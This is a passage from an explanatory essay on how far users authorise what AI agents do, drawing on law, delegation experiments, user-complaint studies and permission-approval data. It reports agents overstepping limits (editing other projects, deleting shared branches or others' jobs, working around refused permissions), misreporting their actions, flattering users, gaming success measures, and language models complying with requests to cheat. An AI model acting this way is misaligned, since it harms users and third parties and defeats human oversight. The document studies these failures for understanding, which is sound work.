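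The employer is better protected if it instructs its bank in writing beforehand to refuse orders above a certain amount, which makes that limit on the AI agent's authority binding on the bank as well. A bank that receives the instruction in time and ignores it generally loses the protection of the security procedure, unless the instruction conflicts with the written agreement between the bank and the employer.

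Under regulation 67 of the United Kingdom's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer and the bank agree on the form of consent, so entering the right credentials may count as consent. Under regulation 75, though, a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment.

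Regulation 79 is more relevant to open-ended goals, because it allows refunds of payments that the payer did authorise. It covers payments made by or through the seller, including card payments. The payer has eight weeks to ask for a refund if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the payment was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending and the circumstances. A British traveller whose AI agent spent £2,900 on one night in a hotel might succeed. She would probably fail with the non-refundable ticket, because the test concerns only the amount, and she would have expected that price.

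## Controlled experiments on people who delegate and on AI agents

A bank can refuse to refund the traveller's ticket without knowing what she meant by her instruction. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on what people want when they delegate, in which they pay volunteers to hand over small tasks. Most of the experiments concern choices that are easy to score, such as whether to lie for a few cents. They help to explain why people leave the means to a goal unstated, and show how readily some language models carry out instructions that many people would refuse.

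### Reporting dice through a program

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments in four main studies. The first two studies use a standard test of dishonesty. A participant watches ten die rolls on a screen and reports each result, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

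In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 Americans at random to four groups. One group reported its own rolls. The others used a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

- **Rules.** The participant stated which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Training examples.** The participant chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one sometimes inflated the rolls and one contained only sixes.
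- **A goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study had 801 participants and made delegation optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, and the three delegation rows in the table include only them.

| Way of reporting | People in study 1 | People in study 2 | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant reports her own rolls | 152 | 205 | About 95% |
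| Program follows her rules | 142 | 104 | About 75% |
| Program learns from her chosen examples | 150 | 103 | About 50% |
| Program pursues her chosen goal | 153 | 99 | About 15% |

The two studies had very similar results. Participants in the first study had no choice about whether to delegate, so the similarity helps rule out the explanation that dishonest people chose to delegate more often.

### Why people leave the means unstated

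Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. A participant who writes rules has to spell out the lie, such as telling the program to report a 6 when the die shows a 1. With the dial, she only has to ask for profit, and the program works out the false reports.

If this is right, people sometimes leave a method out of their instructions because they would rather not state it. Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent to get the lowest price it can, and it claims a student discount she is not entitled to. She may have been happy for the agent to claim the discount as long as she did not have to ask, so her silence would be poor evidence that she objected. This motive hardly applies to a non-refundable fare, because nobody is embarrassed to ask for one.

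Some of the results fit this explanation badly. About the same share of people delegated with all three methods, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when the program took examples or a goal, since these offered better cover for cheating. Honesty also fell unexpectedly, from 95% to 75%, among people who wrote rules. These participants had stated every false number themselves, so vagueness cannot explain their behaviour. Perhaps they felt further from the lie when a program reported it, or found it easier to decide once than to lie in ten separate reports. Participants' answers to questions about guilt and responsibility had no clear interpretation.

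The scoring may account for part of the result. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had an 86% chance of counting as a cheat. The actual rate was between 84% and 88%. If the positions were evenly spaced, moving the dial one notch away from accuracy was worth only about four cents. A participant who did this may have been compromising between two reasonable aims.

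However, random settings cannot explain how many people chose "maximize profit". Of participants who moved the dial off "maximize accuracy" at random, one in six would have landed there. The actual share was between a third and a half, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the experiments. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

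Participants might also have taken the dial as permission. Researchers who offer a setting called "maximize profit" seem to imply that choosing it is acceptable, whereas they don't imply this by offering a blank list of rules. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with other labels, from "not prioritize profit at all" to "fully prioritize profit". But those labels also present profit as a normal goal, so the test doesn't exclude this explanation.

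The die-roll task leaves less room for innocent misunderstanding than most real errands. The only way to earn more than 35 cents was to misreport the rolls, and a participant who understood the task could work that out. She could hardly claim that she had authorised the extra profit but not the misreporting. When a traveller asks for a low price, there are many honest ways to get one, such as flying on a Tuesday, so it is harder to infer from her goal that she wanted a dishonest discount, even if she did.

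### Instructions in ordinary words

The third study is closer to how people usually instruct an AI agent, which is by typing a sentence. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to report die rolls themselves and to write short instructions for two delegates, a person and a language model. According to the participants, 25% of their instructions were meant to ask for some cheating, which is about the same as with rules and far below the rate with the dial.

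The figure of about 15% honest participants therefore applies to one kind of control panel, not to delegation to AI in general. A typed instruction can be as vague as a dial, but the writer has to put what she wants into words, and some participants explicitly told the AI to cheat. One participant quoted in the press release asked for as much money as possible and then added "please cheat for the maximum".

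People also did not ask for significantly more cheating from the language model than from the human delegate. Each participant wrote instructions for both, so some may have kept the two consistent, which would hide a difference.

The fourth study, which used a tax game, did find a small difference. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare it. Declared income was taxed at 35%, and the tax went to the Red Cross, so under-reporting took money from a charity that most of them supported. On average, they wanted the human delegate to declare 85.0% of their income and the language model to declare 82.9%. This gap of about two percentage points is small for one person, but the researchers note that it could add up to a lot of lost tax across a population.

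*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when software acted for them in a game where group members have to contribute to avoid a shared loss. Participants in that game benefit if the group succeeds, whereas in the die-roll task they gain only by cheating. Whether delegating makes people behave better or worse seems to depend on what the task rewards and how they give their instructions.

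### Choosing someone who will do it

People can also influence the means by choosing who carries out the task. In three laboratory experiments, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010, *Self-Interest through Delegation*) had participants repeatedly decide how much money to share with a recipient, or hire someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when hired delegates decided, and in many cases close to nothing. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* explains that participants tended to choose the delegates who would give away the least.

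Köbis and colleagues found something similar in a supplementary study, where participants saw the past die-roll reports of several possible delegates and preferred the dishonest ones, whether human or machine. Participants were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

Such a choice can reveal what someone wants even if her instruction doesn't. Suppose two travel programs are on sale, and one is advertised as finding discounts "other services won't touch". A traveller who sees the advertisement, picks that program because of it, and then types an innocent request for a cheap holiday has given some evidence that she is willing to let the program bend the rules. On Dougherty's evidential account, her choice could count towards the scope of her consent. We couldn't draw the same inference if the program had come with her phone, because she wouldn't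 have chosen it.

### Who gets the blame

A person might also delegate an unpleasant decision because she expects someone else to get the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this on groups of four students in Zurich. One player, the dictator, could split 20 points fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for himself and a second player and one each for the other two. He could also hand the decision to the second player, who could not refuse it.

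One of the two players who might lose out could then punish the others, giving up one point to take away as many as seven from them. Both players decided in advance what they would do in every possible case, and the computer picked which of them could punish. The researchers measured blame by the size of the deduction.

When dictators chose the unfair split themselves, they lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31, and the second player lost 3.96. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible and only 17% when it was not. Delegating was the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly.

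In a ten-round version, punishment stayed stable as players gained experience, and the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

Another version replaced the second player's decision with a computerised die, which everybody knew would choose the unfair split 40% of the time. Dictators who used the die and got an unfair result lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for those who chose the unfair split directly. Handing the decision to the die reduced the punishment by 36%, compared with 69% for handing it to a person.

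An AI agent selects a fare by working through the options, as a human delegate would, but a customer who feels cheated cannot fine it, any more than she could fine a die. Bartling and Fischbacher did not test software that makes choices, so their results do not show how much blame would stay with its user. An AI agent also often has a company behind it, which might attract the blame that the die could not.

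To explain the pattern, Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility based on how much each person's act raised the chance of the bad result. Let *p* be the chance of an unfair split before anyone acts, and β the chance that the second player will choose it once he has the decision. Delegating raises the chance from *p* to β, and the second player's choice raises it from β to certainty. If β is greater than *p*, their shares of responsibility are:

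- dictator: (β − *p*) / (1 − *p*)
- second player: (1 − β) / (1 − *p*)

In a separate session, participants estimated on average that 34% of second players would be unfair. Delegating barely changed the likelihood of an unfair result, so the dictator's share of responsibility was only 0.02. This measure of responsibility predicted punishment better than did the unfairness of the result or the unkindness of each player's intention.

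In the holiday case, the measure would make a user's responsibility depend heavily on what people expect her AI agent to do. Suppose her medical appointment would have been safe if she had done the booking herself, so that *p* is close to zero. Her share is then about 0.01 if such programs cancel appointments in 1% of cases, and about 0.9 if they do so in 90%. This fits the idea that someone who knows how a program tends to behave has less of an excuse. But the measure predicts how people punish and doesn't show that they are right to do so. It also leaves out what the user could have done to prevent the cancellation, such as withholding access to her calendar.

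People can escape some blame by acting through an intermediary, even one who has little choice. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which a dictator could share $10 with a recipient or first take money from an intermediary, who had to share whatever was left. The recipient got nothing whether the dictator kept the $10 or took all $10 from the intermediary, but an observer punished the dictator less in the second case. A user might similarly escape some blame by routing a decision through software that can only do what she wants.

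But using an intermediary can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either a decision maker or a spokesperson announce how the decision maker had divided some money. Unlike the second player in Zurich, the spokesperson had not made the decision. Where there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. The researchers attribute this to the way spokespersons delivered the news. A company that refuses a refund and has an AI agent tell the customer may therefore not deflect any blame, particularly if the message is badly worded.

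### When ordinary people say that someone consented

People can condemn an act and still think that the person it was done to consented. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers gave American adults short stories in which one person lies to get another's agreement. Most respondents thought the deceived person had given valid consent, although most philosophers hold that a lie about an important fact makes consent invalid.

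In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank falsely tells her that he is single. Asked whether she had consented, respondents gave an average rating of 77 on a scale from 0 to 100, and only 12% gave less than 50. They still rated the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85 out of 100.

A medical story is closer to the traveller's situation because the patient's decision depends on money. He will agree to a bunion operation only if insurance covers it, and the doctor lies that it does. Respondents largely thought the patient had consented, but not when the doctor performed the same unwanted procedure without any agreement while the patient was under general anaesthetic. One respondent wrote that the patient should have checked with the insurance company himself.

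To test whether respondents were simply counting any "yes" as consent, Sommers had participants rate consent in three sexual encounters on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.46 when the man had lied about being married, 3.92 when he had got the woman drunk and 3.15 when he had threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret. All three women had agreed, so respondents must have thought that a lie undermines agreement less than a threat or alcohol does.

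But the kind of lie mattered in another experiment, in which 152 people read about a man who had told one of three lies. The average consent rating out of 100 was 79 when he had lied about being married, 46 when he had lied about his HIV status, and 26 when he had pretended to be his twin brother. Sommers concludes that people think a lie defeats consent when it concerns the essence of the act, but not when it concerns something peripheral.

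This explanation could be circular, because people might call a feature essential exactly when they think a lie about it defeats consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looked for an independent measure in how people describe actions. A test based on whether someone does one thing "by" doing another predicted people's judgements of consent, but a test based on what someone is "basically doing" did not.

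If people reason in this way about AI agents, many would probably say the traveller consented to a non-refundable fare. She wanted a flight and got one, and the refund conditions seem minor. It is less clear whether they would say she consented to insurance, because it is a separate product. Cancelling her medical appointment is like the operation under anaesthetic, since she never agreed to anything of that kind.

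However, in all of these stories the person agrees to an act that someone has proposed. The traveller named only a result, and nobody proposed the fare to her. The stories therefore don't show whether respondents who blame a patient for not checking with his insurer would also blame the traveller for not asking about refunds, or would think that checking was the AI agent's job.

Related work suggests that people would not excuse someone for failing to think before she authorises a goal. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found that ordinary people judge whether consent is valid by whether the person is able to make autonomous decisions, even if she doesn't use that ability. By that standard, a competent adult who types an instruction while watching television can consent as validly as one who has spent an hour on it.

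Such surveys are relevant to disputes because jurors often have to apply the word "consent" with little guidance, though Sommers does not think the surveys decide what the law should be. Some people may also fail to complain about deception because they think they have given up their rights. For example, a traveller who believes she "agreed to it" may never ask for her $700 back.

### What the language models did

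Köbis and colleagues also tested how delegates respond to the instructions. For the die-roll task, they recruited 975 people to carry out four of the written instructions each. The delegates earned five cents for every report that matched what the instruction's writer had expected, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. The researchers gave the same instructions to a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

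People and software followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the writer of the instructions wanted maximum cheating, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and people in 42%. In the tax game, which had 869 human delegates, GPT-4 complied in 61% of cases and people in 26%. Differences in wording did not explain the gap in the die-roll task. GPT-4 still complied when given instructions written for people, and many people still refused instructions written for a machine.

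In January 2025, the researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and an earlier version of GPT-4. Llama complied with 79% of the 55 die-roll instructions that asked for full cheating, and the other three complied with 98%. All four models were released in 2023 or 2024 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so these percentages may not hold for the AI agents now on sale.

In these tests the models did what their users wanted at someone else's expense. If the traveller asks her nephew to claim a student discount for her, he may refuse because he would be ashamed to do it. If she uses software that lacks this reluctance, the airline loses that protection. Her own complaint would be weaker, since she asked for the false claim.

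The experiments could not show whether a model would take actions beyond its instructions, such as cancelling an appointment. Each model could only report ten numbers or an amount of income, so it could not buy something extra or contact a third party. Developers do test newer systems for this. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

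### Telling a model what it may not do

Köbis and colleagues tried to reduce the cheating by adding one of three messages, either to the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions that the user does not see, or to the end of the user's instruction. A general message reminded the model that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. A specific one added that misreporting a die roll is a form of dishonesty. The third prohibited misreporting "under any circumstances".

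GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received. The three newer models mostly kept cheating, except when the outright prohibition came at the end of the user's instruction. The researchers suggest that the newer models may have been more strongly optimised to please users, but they did not test this.

In the tax game, the prohibition at the end of the user's instruction again worked best. The other two messages also produced mostly honest behaviour in that position, except with Llama. The specific message had no clear effect in the system prompt.

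A general appeal to good behaviour was therefore less reliable than a ban that named the act. Similarly, the courts in the nursing home cases wanted clear words before they would treat a broad document as permission for arbitration. If the pattern carries over to bookings, "never buy a ticket I can't cancel" should restrain an AI agent better than "be careful with my money". That is uncertain, because the experiments tested prohibitions on lying, and buying a non-refundable ticket involves no lie.

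The messages worked best in the user's own prompt, which creates a practical problem. A user who wants to cheat will not add a sentence forbidding it, as Köbis and colleagues recognise. A traveller who wants to protect herself has good reason to add one, but she may not foresee every danger. She might remember to forbid non-refundable tickets and never imagine that a program would cancel an appointment. A developer can foresee more of these dangers from other customers' complaints, but it usually puts standing instructions in the system prompt, where the messages worked less well on these models.

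Köbis and colleagues also suggest two changes that could reduce dishonest delegation. The first is to make doing the task oneself the default. After trying the die-roll or tax task with and without delegating, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. The second is to avoid controls that let people claim not to know how a program will interpret their instructions. Neither change would stop software from misreading an honest request.

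### Deciding what an instruction asked for

Researchers have to decide what an instruction meant before they can judge whether a delegate obeyed it. Köbis and colleagues did this in three ways for the die-roll task. They asked the people who wrote the instructions which numbers they had expected the delegate to report, and they had GPT-4 and 98 other people classify the text.

The writers classed 25% of the instructions as dishonest, GPT-4 classed 26% and the human readers 40%. They disagreed mainly about partial cheating, which the readers saw in 25% of the instructions, the writers in 10% and GPT-4 in 8%. The writers answered afterwards and may have wanted to look more honest than they had been. Or the readers, who had been asked to look for dishonesty, may have seen some that was not there.

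Of the theories of consent discussed earlier, the mental account favours the writer's own answer, if she is sincere, while Dougherty's evidential account gives more weight to the readers' answers. Collecting more instructions would not settle which answer to use, because a larger sample would only give a more precise measure of the disagreement.

Both people and GPT-4 behaved erratically when the person instructing them wanted only partial cheating. Köbis and colleagues think this may reflect the ambiguity of the instructions. A human assistant could normally ask "do you want me to round up a little?", but the delegates in the experiment had no way to ask.

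An experiment that did allow questions would need a standard for when asking was necessary, because a model that asks more often is not necessarily better at respecting the traveller's wishes. It is sensible to ask her about refunds before buying a $700 ticket, but a question about seat colour wastes her time.

Compliance with a budget is easier to score, because test designers don't need a theory of consent to see that a holiday that costs $3,040 is over the limit. But an AI agent could stay within the budget and still cancel the traveller's appointment. To count this as a failure, the designers must first specify what a request for a holiday permits, and the traveller and the company might disagree about that.

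The die-roll and tax experiments also concern a different kind of wrong from most of the traveller's complaints. Participants who asked for cheating wanted money at the expense of the researchers or the Red Cross. Nobody spent a participant's savings or used her personal data, so the experiments did not test what she would permit a delegate to do to her. They are good evidence about how people treat others through a delegate, which is relevant to the student discount but not to the non-refundable fare.

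The tax game's results exclude many of the instructions that people wrote. The researchers recruited 993 participants and excluded 41 who were probably bots. They then excluded another 257, about 27% of the remainder, because their instructions made no sense for the task. Most of these people had misunderstood the task and asked the delegate to apply the tax or change its rate. Removing them allowed a fair comparison of human and machine delegates, but companies that sell AI agents cannot exclude customers who misunderstand what they are delegating.

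## Field studies and reported incidents

Field studies include confused users like those Köbis and colleagues excluded from the tax game, and participants' tasks matter to them. Most of the field evidence comes from programmers, who took up AI agents early. They usually give agents code and files rather than passport or bank card details.

### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what they call agentic delegation failures, in which an AI agent departs from the user's expectations about how it should carry out a task, even if the task succeeds. They excluded complaints that a program wasn't good enough at something.

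Researchers collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people from eight communities on the discussion site Reddit, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They listed failure types from 120 posts, then used a language model to search for types they had missed, which added six. The same model labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. When they checked a sample by hand, about 95% of the model's labels were right, but it had missed about a third of the failures.

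| Group | Share of failures | What the AI agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without progress (15.4%); uses far more time or money than the task warrants (9.1%); stops too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction (13.0%); departs from the expected or approved course (11.5%); makes a plan the user did not ask for (1.8%); fails to adapt to changes (0.5%) |
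| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreports its actions (10.3%), the user's files and systems (3.2%), its own tools (3.1%) or a source (0.8%) |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Takes on work outside the task (7.5%); takes a consequential step without asking (4.2%); gets round a security control (1.3%); asks needlessly (1.2%); acts outside its role (0.8%); hands too much to other AI agents (0.6%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds too certain (3.6%); gives in to a mistaken user (1.4%); flatters or over-apologises (1.3%); overrates its own work (0.5%) |
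| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Discloses data to people or programs that should not have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Meets the measure of success without achieving its purpose |

These figures are shares of complaints, and people are more likely to post about something unusual or infuriating. About 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but a failure rate can't be calculated from this because nobody knows how many tasks the posters had delegated.

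Vague instructions explain only some of the complaints. Users reported 863 cases in which a program ignored an explicit instruction. They reported 774 in which it did extra work or took a consequential step without asking, and in some of those the user had also set a clear limit. In one of the researchers' examples, a programmer tells an AI agent to work in a single folder and then finds it editing files elsewhere, which is clearly wrong even without a theory of the scope of consent.

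Adherence failures fell from 31% of the total to 21% over the 18 months, while the share of termination and resource failures rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, and that users therefore give them larger tasks with more room for waste. If so, disputes may increasingly be about things the user never mentioned.

### What users had expected without saying

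Many of the complaints involve an expectation the user had not stated. The most common complaint is that a program kept running without making progress. Few people would think to add "stop if you have nothing to show after twenty minutes", but they assume it, especially when they pay for the computing.

Users also assumed that an AI agent would check with them before doing something hard to undo. In one illustration, a programmer asks for small changes to a program and expects to review them. The agent makes the changes and immediately publishes them to the shared copy of the project, overwriting work that the programmer had kept tidy for colleagues to review. The programmer had not said whether it should publish anything. A language model wrote each of these illustrations from a batch of 10 to 15 real reports, so they show typical incidents rather than particular events.

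A GitHub Copilot user complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, that a human co-developer "would pause and ask". This is the standard that agency law applies to a human agent, and the user seems to have applied it to software without noticing. Complaints about a failure to ask outnumbered complaints about needless requests for confirmation by 276 to 81. This doesn't show that users want more questions overall, because someone who has lost work has more reason to post than someone who has clicked a few extra buttons.

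Users also had unstated expectations about method. One wanted an AI agent to advise on a document, and it began rewriting the text. Another spent a long time reviewing an agent's plans, which kept adding components the project already had. Both agents may have served the goals as stated. Mittal and colleagues cite a study of "delegation regret" by Pochampally and colleagues, in which people often regretted that an AI agent had overstepped even when they rated the result as successful. The traveller might enjoy the holiday and still object to how the AI agent arranged it.

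### Failures that users remember and failures they miss

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. They first asked each participant to recall a time when something had gone wrong. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 types. The researchers then showed each participant descriptions and short stories of five types and asked whether they had experienced them. With this prompting, every type was reported by at least one participant.

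The number of people who had experienced a type of problem had almost no relation to how often participants recalled it unprompted or how often it appeared on Reddit. For instance, 13 of 16 participants had experienced excessive flattery, but none had mentioned it unprompted. Asking customers for their complaints is therefore a poor way to find out what AI agents do. The survey's estimates are rough, since only 14 to 17 people rated each type.

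Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. These included getting round security controls, taking consequential steps without asking and misreporting what had been done. A traveller notices a bad hotel on arrival but may not discover that her fare is non-refundable until she needs to cancel, so people who haven't complained may not yet know that something went wrong.

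People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined one, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to repair the damage. The survey may also have missed those who were hurt most, because it recruited frequent users and so excluded people who had given up on AI agents.

Continuing to use an AI agent is weak evidence that someone accepts what it did. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond the task, discarded all its changes and made the correction by hand. The participant rated the failure as only "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again, but began to set explicit limits and to check the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

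### What people say they would never allow

In a second study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98% were more willing than usual to let an AI agent read things without changing them, and 81% were more willing when its access had clear limits. Two-thirds were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

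In the survey, 62% of respondents said they would never give an AI agent access to sensitive data, 59% would never let it see email or other personal information, and 56% would never give it full control of a computer. They were programmers answering about coding tools and might feel differently about a travel service, but by the same standards many of them would not give the holiday program the passport details it needs.

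The volunteers came through professional contacts and social media, so these percentages do not describe the public. They are also self-reported. Nearly half of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work described telling the program to generate it and reading nothing.

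### How often people click "approve"

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier figure, from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%.

Neither figure proves carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. Plans appear less often than requests and describe the proposed work in ordinary language. Users may also reject a plan just to get a better version, so the comparison doesn't measure attention alone.

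To test how closely people read permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

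Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the test may exaggerate the problem. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would not harm them, and someone protecting her own files might look more carefully. The decline within a session is more convincing, because it is hard to explain without fatigue or habit and it matches what Salerno and colleagues heard in interviews.

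Many users stop answering permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the program not to ask again about commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that experienced users increasingly let Claude Code run without any manual approval, according to the text reprinted by The Greek Courier. Anthropic interprets this as trust building gradually, but adds that some people may just be changing a default that never suited them.

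Tiredness is another explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but the file can contain any instructions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

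### Whether a habitual click is consent

Suppose a traveller's AI agent has asked her to approve 50 steps, and she has clicked "allow" each time. The 51st request is to buy a non-refundable fare, and she approves it without reading it.

There is a good case that she has consented. She knows what the button does, nobody forced her to press it, and the request named the purchase. On Dougherty's account, the public meaning of an action overrides the person's private state of mind, and the public meaning of "allow" is plain. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers found that ordinary people also tend to treat a competent adult's agreement as valid even if she gave it no thought. She may even have been sensible not to read the request. If almost every request is harmless, checking them all could be more trouble than an occasional mistake, and by skipping them she takes a risk she could have avoided.

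The case against treating a reflexive approval as consent is that, on the mental account, it may carry no intention to permit this purchase. The evidential account helps the company less than it first appears, because it depends on how well the evidence supports an interpretation of what she meant. A company whose own study found that 95% of people approve a dangerous command late in a session has good reason to doubt that the 51st click is strong evidence of what she meant.

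*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a request for approval may also omit information the user needs. A request to "continue to payment" might complete a purchase whose refund conditions appeared three pages earlier. Even an attentive user would then have approved the payment without approving the loss of her refund. O'Neill's argument about consent under a description applies here.

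A habitual click is best read as consent to what the request plainly showed, in its ordinary form. It is weak support for anything unusual or hidden, particularly when the company relying on it also decided how many requests to send. An airline that sees only a completed purchase has a stronger claim to rely on the click, because it had no part in tiring the user with requests.

Fifty approvals also do not authorise the 51st step. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software should not treat it as a settled preference. Otherwise, the traveller's inattention would gradually expand the agent's authority.

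Someone who switches off the permission requests has made a more deliberate choice, but often between poor options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial products and found that the only alternative to constant requests was often an automated reviewer that users could do little to control. She has consented to let the program run, but her choice is little evidence of whether she would accept a particular act.

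Asking people to write their own rules in advance may not prevent overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an AI agent's actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, those who could write rules mostly chose "ask me", so they still had to make the decisions one at a time. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

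### Four incidents

Interviews and company logs sometimes record both the instruction and what the agent then did. The four cases below all come from programming, and nobody recorded how many similar instructions went well. Two are interviewees' recollections, which Salerno and colleagues collected. Anthropic adapted the other two from its internal incident log to show what its classifier should block, so it had a reason to choose clear examples.

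An interviewee gave an AI agent access to a workspace that held several projects and asked it to change one of them. It changed others as well. The interviewee had not forbidden this, and the agent stayed within the access it had. But the access was only a means of doing the task, and a request to change one project is good evidence that the others should stay as they were. The loss, if any, was the work of finding and reversing the changes. The same interviewee said they had come to trust such tools more as the tools matured.

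A user told Claude Code, an AI agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and it can exist on the user's own computer, on a shared server or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic notes that the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Deletion was not forbidden and was arguably requested, since cleaning up branches usually means deleting them, but it was unclear which branches the user meant. Anthropic's classifier treats everything the AI agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Agency law is more permissive, because implied authority covers what a task reasonably needs. Both would probably reach the same result here, since the deletion was hard to reverse and a single question would have settled the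 matter. Colleagues who used the server could also have lost work, although Anthropic does not report who did or what the user said.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

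Another interviewee was fixing a program with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said, calling this "pretty bizarre".

The user had refused something here, so the case against the AI agent is stronger than in the first two, but it is less certain what the refusal covered. Salerno and colleagues point out that the software may have found an acceptable alternative, and the interviewee could not tell whether it had. Someone who refuses to let a program open a password file may object only to opening that file, or to any use of the password. If the traveller rejects a $700 non-refundable fare because she might have to cancel, an equally non-refundable fare from another airline does not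 meet her objection. The interviewee did not report any lasting damage, but could no longer say what the program was doing.

A user told Claude Code to "cancel my job", meaning a calculation running on a group of shared computers. The agent searched the list of jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. Anthropic notes that that job could have belonged to someone else.

If the deleted job belonged to a colleague, the deletion went beyond the user's request, which covered only her own work. Like the cancellation of the husband's appointment, it was also something she could not authorise, unless her position gave her control over the colleague's jobs. The colleague would have lost hours of computing without delegating anything, clicking anything or knowing that an AI agent was involved.

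## Technical ways of recording and limiting what was authorised

When the user told Claude Code to "cancel my job", it had to guess which job was hers, which put a colleague's work at risk. If the shared computers had let it delete only her own jobs, a wrong guess could not have affected anyone else's. Several technical designs place limits like this outside the language model, where ordinary software can enforce them. Developers also train models to interpret instructions better. Each approach implies a view of what authorisation is, and we can test that view against the holiday booking.

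### Authorisation as access

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a website to check that a visitor is an AI agent, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets one online service use a person's account at another without her password. For example, a traveller can use it to let a calendar service read her itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds proof of who she is. An OpenID provider, such as Google, issues an ID token, a small signed file that other sites can verify.

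For an AI agent, the process would have four steps:

1. The traveller logs in to the OpenID provider, which issues her ID token.
2. She registers the AI agent with the provider, or the company that supplies the agent does so in the background. The agent has its own token, which can describe its abilities and limitations.
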